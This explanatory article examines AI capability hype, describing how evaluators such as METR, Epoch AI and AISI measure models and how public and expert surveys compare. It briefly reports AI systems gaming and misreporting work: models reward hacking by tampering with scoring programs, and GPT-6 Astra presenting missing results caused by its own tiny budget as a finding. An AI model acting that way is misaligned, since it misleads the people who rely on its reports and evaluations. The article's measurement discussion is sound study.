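# AI capability hype and the findings of specialist evaluators

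## Who judges AI, and what counts as hype?

AI capability hype is exaggeration about what artificial intelligence can do or will soon be able to do. Most current claims concern large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Some people credit these models with abilities they lack, while others still deny abilities the models showed months ago. Much of this disagreement arises because people have seen different evidence, such as a free chatbot, a month of heavy use of a paid one, a research paper, an unreleased model or the results of a controlled test.

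### The judges

The general public knows AI from free chatbots, news reports and friends. Online enthusiasts and heavy users pay for the strongest models, use them for hours a day and post about their experiences. AI researchers study or build AI systems and publish papers. Staff at AI companies work with models before anyone outside can. Specialist evaluators are people and organisations whose main work is testing AI systems. These groups overlap a good deal. An engineer at Anthropic may publish papers and also post every evening about a coding session, so it helps to know which of these experiences a given claim is based on.

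Four evaluating organisations come up repeatedly. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, collects data on the chips and money behind AI and runs its own tests of new models. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it grew out of a volunteer group tired of "hype and vibes". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before and after release, for instance on how much they could help with a cyberattack. Apollo Research, as it explains in *About Apollo*, looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

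### Three questions that people run together

Public argument about AI tends to merge what models can do today, what they will be able to do within a year or two, and how they will affect jobs, science or security. Tests can measure what models do today. Future models can't be tested yet, so claims about them rest on trends and the forecaster's record. Effects depend on prices, laws and habits as well as ability, and they tend to show up late, in wages or accident figures. Epoch AI divides its research similarly, with capabilities under "progress" and the economy under "impacts".

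Self-driving cars are a good example of this confusion. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) recalls that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, described self-driving in 2015 as "almost...a solved problem". His remark was a premature forecast worded as a description of the present. Thais is too pessimistic, however, in placing safe and reliable autonomous cars beyond the immediate horizon. By 2024 Waymo, Google's sister company, had been selling rides with nobody at the wheel in the Phoenix area for more than three years. We can't tell from either remark what will happen to taxi drivers, because that depends on what a ride costs and where cities let the cars run.

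### Hype and its opposite

Thais considers a claim about performance or ability to be hype if neither reproducible research nor mathematical theory supports it. The support has to hold outside the original experiment, and the claim's wording has to match what the researchers measured. By this standard, a high score on a multiple-choice test does not justify reporting that a model understands language.

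In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022), the philosopher of science Intemann uses "hype" more narrowly, for exaggerated benefits, and calls exaggerated dangers "alarmism", while noting that other scholars call both hype. One case in the paper dates from 1995, when newswires reported that a common class of blood-pressure drugs might raise patients' risk of a heart attack by 60%. The figure was correct, but the story left out that the studies covered only short-acting versions of the drugs at unusually high doses, and that the danger was mainly to people who already had heart disease. Some patients stopped taking their medicine. An AI test score can mislead in the same way, even if it is correct, when someone quotes it without the conditions of the test.

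For AI the wider usage works better, because the same claim is often hopeful to one listener and alarming to another. A security firm would take "This model can do a professional hacker's job" as an advertisement, while a hospital would take it as a warning. Hype, then, is any claim about ability, hopeful or alarming, that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. Critics can produce it too, which is the idea behind "criti-hype", a term that Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* takes from an essay by the technology scholar Lee Vinsel.

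Because the definition depends on the evidence available at the time, a claim can be hype and still come true, and a careful forecast can turn out wrong without having been hype. To find out which group judged AI best, one has to check both whether the evidence supported each group's claims when they were made and whether those claims came true.

Intemann argues that how much evidence a claim needs depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt noticed damage to the eggs of laboratory mice and traced it to bisphenol A, a chemical leaching from their plastic cages and water bottles. Hunt warned the public on thin evidence, and industry representatives called it alarmism. But the chemical was also in baby bottles, and Intemann thinks it reasonable to require less evidence for a warning when the possible harm falls on infants. Warnings about AI deserve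 the same allowance, up to a point. Saying that a model might help someone build a weapon requires less evidence than saying that it can, and the problem arises when "might" is changed to "can" before the claim reaches a headline.

The opposite error is underestimation, which is claiming less ability than the available evidence supports. It is easy to do this by accident, by testing an old or cheap model, or testing a good one badly, and then reporting that "AI" cannot do the job. Pointing out that nobody has tested a model on some task is caution rather than underestimation, because it only describes the evidence.

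### Older versions of the same mistakes

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's own sentences back into questions. Many users came to feel that the program understood and cared about them, including some who knew how simple it was. This tendency to read understanding into a program's words is called the ELIZA effect.

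The AI effect is the opposite tendency, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics objected that the machine relied on brute-force search. They had a point about the nature of intelligence, and some philosophers defend such reclassification as a real conceptual distinction. But the match did show that a computer could beat the best human at chess.

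AI winters are periods in which disappointed expectations lead funders to cut support. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the National Research Council stopped funding it after spending about 20 million dollars. In Britain the Lighthill report of 1973 had a similar effect on AI research generally. The usual histories describe one winter in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, disputes the earlier one because membership of the main American AI society almost tripled between 1973 and mid-1978, to about 3,500. Funders did make cuts in those years, but Haigh's figures are evidence against the idea that the field shrank. His next column places the real winter, a slump of two decades,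 after the 1980s boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

Some insiders saw the downturn of the late 1980s coming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) prints a panel discussion from a 1984 conference, held at the height of the commercial excitement. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987.

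### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It might consist of 500 faulty programs, with a point for each one the model repairs. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that the score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because anyone who judges a model's ability from its score has already assumed something about what ability at the task consists of.

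Some tasks are verifiable, which means a machine can check the result, for example by running tests on a repaired program. A legal brief has no such check, so somebody has to judge it.

An agent is a model set up to take many steps by itself with tools such as a browser or a code editor. It might open a file, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again, for hours if the budget allows.

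Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or a larger computing budget. It can change results greatly. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, performance on software tasks rose by about 25% when researchers raised the budget for each task from 1 million to 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and might have mistaken it for a limit of the model.

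A larger computing budget does not improve results on every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps mostly where an agent can check its own work, as it can in code. The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives a more tentative account of the healthcare result, which might also come from the graders or from the single, simple agent set-up that the researchers used throughout. Because the set-up was simple, the paper treats its figures as a lower bound on what models can do.

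### One release, five views

An imaginary company announces that its model, Heron, solves 80% of a software benchmark. The company's staff have used Heron for four months. They have watched it repair their own software, keep deleting files for two weeks, and run on budgets that no customer would pay for. They also know which tools and how many attempts went into the 80% figure, while everyone else has to look for those details in a footnote.

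A specialist evaluator also gets Heron early. Such access is now common. METR's *Updates* list pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The evaluator's team gives Heron 100 hacking tasks. Heron solves 35 on a small budget and 60 on a budget twenty times larger, and its score is still rising when the team stops. The team therefore reports that Heron can solve at least 60 of these tasks with this set-up. The team didn't test whether Heron can draft a decent contract, so that remains unknown.

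On release day, a programmer with the most expensive subscription leaves Heron running overnight as an agent and wakes up to a working video game. The programmer's post about it reaches two million people. It is entirely true but leaves out four earlier attempts that failed. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) goes further than calling such posts selective, and argues that viral posts and influencers' endorsements actively generate hype when they exaggerate.

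Most people first hear of Heron through a headline such as "AI now does a programmer's job", which turns a test result into a claim about employment. Curious readers then try the free version, which is a smaller, cheaper model without tools. When it gets a train time wrong, they conclude that Heron is overhyped, though their judgement is fair only for the smaller model.

A university group tests the same cheap sibling model on legal questions, because that is the model its grant will cover, and the model gets half of them wrong. The group publishes its paper fourteen months later, when Heron already has two successors, and warns in the abstract that "AI" is unreliable in legal reasoning.

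*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models on applied tasks. It compared the models using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind its later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole.

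The 10.45-point gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates. Fewer than one in five of the papers they could examine in full gave one. Among the 746 papers that did, and whose models had a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those may be the more careful papers, or the estimated dates may inflate the larger figure. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any of the experiments with better models, so nobody knows how many of the negative findings would change, and Heron's successors, for example, might fail the same legal questions.

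## How do specialist evaluators measure what a model can do?

Most benchmarks are a poor guide to how capable the best models are. A score of 70% means little outside the benchmark it comes from, and once several models score above 95%, which evaluators call saturation, their results no longer show which is best. METR wanted a scale that people could relate to their own work, so it measures the difficulty of a task by how long the task takes a skilled person.

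### Timing people, then models

A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. It estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

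METR starts by collecting self-contained tasks whose results a program can score. The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software jobs that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

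Next, METR pays people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

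METR's staff then choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it, and test it on a small practice set. After that, the model makes six separate attempts at every task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model earns points without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. The whole process takes at least a week or two.

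Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is 0.5, so the model succeeds half the time. Each doubling of t lowers the value in the bracket by β.

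If a model has a horizon of 16 hours and β = 0.6, its chance of success on a one-hour task, four halvings below the horizon, is σ(2.4), or about 92%. On a 32-hour task, it is σ(−0.6), or about 35%. At the 80% horizon, σ(x) = 0.8, so x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, and 16 hours halved 2.31 times is about 3.2 hours. Someone who wants at least four successes in five can therefore expect them only on tasks of up to about three hours.

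Some jobs need a higher success rate than that before automating them is worthwhile. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the method's main authors gives 98% as an example. The formula puts our imaginary model's 98% horizon at about 11 minutes, but the curve is unreliable that far out. The note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, because even a perfect model could not score 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

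The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as the time a model can work by itself. Models that succeed are usually several times faster than the people METR timed. A model's chance of success also differs between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

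Evaluators also choose the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and treats the logistic curve as a convenient form rather than an account of how models fail. The paper also tries a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves rank the models similarly, but their estimates can differ away from the 50% point. With exponential decay, our imaginary model's 80% horizon would be a little over five hours instead of 3.2.

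Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the scale probably made progress in those two years look faster than it was.

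### When the longest tasks run out

METR needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails to locate the model's 50% point, and it is running short of tasks that models fail. Cotra (2026) described this shortage in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, soon after joining METR. The suite had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated that model's 50% point at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

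METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of tasks at random from its own suite, refits the curve and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When a model still fails only a handful of long tasks, leaving out two or three of them can move the estimate by days. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the organisation's warnings about how noisy these estimates are should be taken literally.

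Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, exceeded the suite's range. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and now labels every measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Saturation mainly makes the upper bound less certain. For Opus 4.6, the lower bound is about half the estimate, while the upper bound is more than five times the estimate, so ranking the very best models by time horizon is close to worthless. It is much safer to say that one of them can do many day-long software tasks.

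The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, having three people do one 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000 before bonuses and failed attempts, and a hundred such tasks could cost a million dollars. A reply to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that collecting the existing human times, which are still incomplete, took several researcher-years. It adds that most jobs longer than 16 hours aren't self-contained. They involve other people, and METR's January note says that none of its tasks includes a conversation with a manager or a colleague. A "three-year horizon" could therefore mean that a model can do a three-year project either with normal supervision or alone.

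METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and reports that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks. Some would take people far longer than anything in the old suite. Others depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff rated none of the results as clearly useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

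For tasks like these, METR has to replace an automatic score with a person's opinion, which is slower and easier to dispute. It has also begun to use other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one task, making a small language model train faster, and on information from Anthropic. That judgement may well be right, but it rests on a different kind of evidence from a curve fitted to hundreds of results.

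### Errors in the human times

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the most thorough criticism of the method, focuses on the people METR timed and concludes that the graph can't be fixed. Witkin argues that METR used too few people, recruited them mainly through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. By Witkin's count, METR had about three successful attempts for each HCAST task. In a small side test on METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it solved problems 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors did.

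ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. This widened the error bars by only 14%, though Witkin had expected properly calculated ones to be enormous. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If METR's contractors as a group were unusually slow or fast, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

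The errors don't all point the same way, though.

| Source of error | Effect on the reported horizon | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors are new to the code they work on | Too long, if the comparison is with an experienced employee | 5 to 18 times in METR's side test |
| Hourly pay gives contractors a reason to work slowly | Too long | Unknown; METR also pays bonuses for speed |
| Models may have trained on public tasks and solutions | Too long | Unknown; about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions |
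| METR leaves failed human attempts out of its times | Too short | 28–47%, according to ErnestScribbler |
| METR uses the geometric mean | Shorter than with the ordinary average | Ordinary averages would be about 25% higher |
| METR estimated 26 of the 31 longest times without a full human test | Could go either way | Unknown |

METR accepts the point about experience and says that its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project. It suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. On that reading, the largest figure in the table reflects whom the model is being compared with rather than an error. It would still be wrong to tell a company that a model with a five-hour horizon can replace five hours of its best engineer's work, because that engineer might do the same five-hour task in one hour.

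METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single number. If every horizon were ten times too long, the error would equal about 3.3 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, models would reach any given level about 23 months later than the graph implies, which is a modest correction for most purposes.

Witkin answers that the errors may grow with the length of the task. If specialists would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, METR has stretched the top of its scale and real progress is slower than it looks. This worry is reasonable, but the reanalysis so far goes against it, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version ErnestScribbler tried. The data were not sufficient to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would compress the top of the scale and make progress look too slow.

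The choice of tasks has changed the measured trend more than any of this. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Progress was fast on both suites, but the doubling time is too uncertain to quote to the nearest week.

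### One score from many benchmarks

A capabilities index avoids human timing altogether. It works out how hard each test is from the results of the models that took it. For a mathematics index in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI used this formula for the chance that model i answers question j correctly:

P(correct) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

The model's ability is θ and the question's difficulty is b. The factor a, called discrimination, is large if the question sharply separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of all three that best fit the observed results. The curve is the same as METR's, with ability in place of log₂ h and difficulty in place of log₂ t. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while the index infers it from the models' results.

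The advantage is that models don't need to have taken the same tests. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share a harder one, all three can go on a single scale, even though A would score zero on the harder one. Evaluators can then compare models from different years, even after the early benchmarks have saturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works this way, and Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI.

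The drawback is that the units mean nothing by themselves. To match the ECI, Epoch set its mathematics scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and one point doesn't correspond to any amount of human work. A single score also hides differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives that OpenAI model an ECI of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software alone it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer who chose by the overall score would therefore pick the weaker model for software.

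An index also inherits the bias of the tests it combines. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons, and that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were improving two to three times faster than other models. But those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Machines can check answers in these fields, so companies can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. If models have improved more slowly at work that is harder to check, the index overstates their general progress.

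Epoch's fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Epoch says these limits might explain the result, as might a shortage of older data. The limits also raise the question of how much help a model should get in a test.

AISI found that scores on software tasks rise with the token budget, so a tight budget can make any of these figures too low, probably most of all on long tasks. METR checks whether the models it tests had enough tokens. The scaffold can also affect scores. When METR moved from its own software to Inspect, AISI's testing software, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did significantly worse on the old tasks, and GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from about nine minutes to six. The difference almost vanished on the enlarged suite.

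Expensive elicitation, however, can lead customers to overestimate a model, because a score that took $100 of computing per task doesn't show what the model will do on a cheap subscription.

### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

Even if METR's human times were perfect and its supply of long tasks endless, its tasks would still be tidier than most work, as Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper. A program scores the result, so each task needs a clear right answer. Nobody else changes the files while the model works. Few tasks penalise a single mistake or require the model to conserve a scarce resource. The paper turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. Witkin points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline.

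The 30% figure is out of date for current models. It describes models from early 2025 and before, when the best had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours. But later findings support the concern it raised about this kind of test. METR found that results are substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program runs its checks, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that extrapolated horizons are far longer than those OpenAI reports for its own internal work.

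METR partly agrees. It says on its website that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work, and it gives the tidiness of the tasks as one reason. In the January note, it adds that companies can turn any task a machine can grade into a training exercise, so a test-maker who wants to avoid overestimating real ability has to build more realistic exercises than the companies do, which is hard.

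METR also found similar exponential growth outside software, though from very different starting points. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models perceived images poorly. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

This defence is good enough to support the claim that AI is improving quickly at many things, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job this year. The best way to find out is to test the model on that job.

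### Giving models real jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, in 23 fields, that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In nearly half of the failures the work was not good enough, and in many others it was incomplete.

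Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A reader who remembered only the first number would now be wrong by a factor of 16. Someone who had tried a different leading model could also be far off, since the same announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The index scores each project as a success or a failure, so a draft that a person could finish in ten minutes counts as a failure. This understates how useful the models are as assistants. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and a definite product, so they are better defined than most salaried jobs, and in that respect the index overstates how close the models are to replacing an employee.

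In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its staff regularly do, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results against the standard for an employee. In the first round, in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading that as two-thirds of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier criteria, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. Someone without experience of such experiments might have believed it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house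 style to copy, but still crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read.

However, Epoch had dropped a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now hand part of that work to AI. A test that removes whatever models have mastered will keep showing failures as long as any hard tasks remain, so its average is a poor measure of what share of the office's work AI already does.

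The second round came three weeks later, with newer versions of the leading models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's own capabilities index. That gap is the best evidence here that a benchmark-based index can miss something an employer would notice within a week.

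Both rounds are small, and the tasks come from one organisation that studies AI, so the percentages may not apply to a law firm or a hospital. The faults Hong describes seem less specific to Epoch. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone hoping to make such tests cheaper by having a model mark them.

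## What do the public and AI researchers believe AI can do?

Most people never see a time horizon or a capabilities index. They form their beliefs about AI by using it, reading about it or working on it. Pollsters have surveyed these beliefs extensively, but they have mostly asked whether people welcome AI rather than what people think it can do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. The largest group dealt with how people perceive or trust AI in general, and the average paper used the word "trust" more than 100 times. People can trust a weak program or distrust a strong one, so their trust in AI is a poor measure of what they think it can do. The evidence is also skewed toward the United States, which more than a quarter of the studies covered, and only about a tenth compared several countries.

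### Eight jobs, two groups

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on beliefs about AI's present abilities. Pew, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It asked both groups to compare the AI of the time with people who do each of eight jobs. The table leaves out the answer "about the same".

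| Job | AI better: public | AI better: experts | AI worse: public | AI worse: experts | Not sure: public | Not sure: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive someone somewhere | 19% | 51% | 37% | 26% | 23% | 5% |
| Provide customer service | 19% | 42% | 47% | 38% | 16% | 4% |
| Decide who gets a loan | 19% | 41% | 39% | 31% | 23% | 10% |
| Make a medical diagnosis | 26% | 41% | 33% | 31% | 26% | 9% |
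| Write a news story | 19% | 33% | 41% | 47% | 20% | 4% |
| Decide who gets parole | 10% | 20% | 49% | 48% | 29% | 16% |
| Make a hiring decision | 11% | 19% | 51% | 55% | 22% | 8% |
| Write a song | 14% | 16% | 43% | 62% | 23% | 6% |

For every job, a larger share of experts than of the public thought AI would do better. The gap was 32 percentage points for driving but only two for songs, which is within the margin of error.

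Part of the gap between the public and the experts comes from people who answered "not sure", which is not the same as underestimating AI. Without those answers, 35% of the public and 46% of the experts preferred AI for medical diagnosis, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to about 10. The gap for driving is still 29 points.

Experts rated AI higher than the public did at driving, lending and customer service. For songwriting, the public rated AI higher if we count "about the same" along with "better". Among people who had an opinion, 43% of the public thought AI was at least as good as a professional songwriter, against 34% of the experts. Pew's chart of these results doesn't show this difference because it includes only the "better" answers. On news stories the two groups were almost level, with 49% of the public and 51% of the experts rating AI at least as good.

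Some of the eight questions are only partly about ability. Being "better" at parole decisions could mean predicting reoffending more accurately or treating prisoners more fairly. A respondent might believe that a program predicts well and still answer "worse" because they think a judge should decide. According to Biały and colleagues, earlier research suggests that people support AI that assists human judgement more than AI that replaces it, which may help explain why about half of both groups answered "worse" on parole and hiring.

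Whether AI can drive is more clearly a question of ability, but respondents still had to imagine the conditions. An expert picturing the driverless taxis in Phoenix and a retired farmer picturing an icy road in Minnesota could give opposite answers and both be right.

The public was least unsure about customer service, probably because so many people have used an automated helpdesk. Those helpdesks often run on much weaker programs than the best models of the time, so the 47% who answered "worse" may have been correctly judging the helpdesks rather than the best AI.

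### Thinking, feeling and creating

The American public is more likely than AI experts to expect that AI will "think on its own" within 20 years. Pew Research Center found that 40% of U.S. adults thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 25% of experts. Among experts, 48% thought it unlikely, compared with 22% of the public.

Despite the experts' doubts about whether AI can think, 74% of them in the same survey thought it extremely or very likely to make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of the same Pew Research Center report, quotes an interviewed expert who calls the improvement in productivity "incredible" but says of human-like general intelligence that "we are not there yet".

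In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) reported a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had it. The median member of the public gave 5%, though a quarter of the public put the chance at 25% or more. For 2100, the median estimates were 70% among researchers and 60% among the public.

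The survey also listed 13 achievements, from composing a hit song to developing a scientific theory, and asked which ones an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. Among the public, 68% thought an AI would need it to serve as a therapist, compared with 43% of researchers. The figures were 61% and 33% for acting as a fair judge, and 56% and 34% for writing a complex book. The groups were much closer on developing a scientific theory, at 31% and 25%. In both groups, fewer people thought subjective experience was necessary for composing a top-40 song than for composing evocative music. Among the public, the shares were 24% and 46%.

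The question asked what a therapist's job requires, so these figures don't measure how many people think AI can't be a therapist. The answers do suggest one source of public doubt. Anyone who believes that a good therapist has to feel something, and that today's AI almost certainly feels nothing, has to conclude that it can't match a good therapist, whatever its test scores. Researchers who think feeling is unnecessary can use a trial with patients to settle the question.

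A smaller, mostly European survey found the public more sceptical of machine minds than AI practitioners were. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public in 2025. On a scale from 1 (firm no) to 5 (firm yes), the public averaged 1.44 on whether AI is "capable of thinking and being conscious", and practitioners averaged 2.22. The gap was wider for creativity, with averages of 1.50 and 2.53. Nearly three-quarters of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with about a third of practitioners. Practitioners were still sceptical on balance, since their averages on both questions were below the midpoint of the scale.

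The result on thinking need not contradict Pew's, because Pew asked about the next 20 years and Loakman and Lin asked about the present. Their question also combines thinking with consciousness, so someone who believes that AI reasons but feels nothing cannot answer it accurately. The result is harder to reconcile with that of Dreksler and colleagues, who also asked about the present and found the public slightly more willing to believe. Recruitment may explain some of the difference. Loakman and Lin found people through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey responses, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to take part. Dreksler and colleagues also recruited online, but matched their public sample to the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Their survey is the better guide to what ordinary Americans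 thought, and Loakman and Lin's 212 volunteers should not be taken to represent Europeans.

The disagreement about creativity may also arise partly because people define the word differently. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners are more willing to call a model creative if it produces something new by recombining what it learned, while others expect intention or lived experience. Two people could therefore agree about how good a model's next poem will be and still disagree about whether the model is creative.

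### Mistakes and usefulness

Pew asked its eight questions when most Americans had never used a chatbot. In August 2024, only a third of adults had used one, compared with 98% of the experts. Among people who had used chatbots, Pew found that 61% of the experts called them extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the general public. The difference could reflect the experts' skill, better products or work that suits a chatbot, such as programming.

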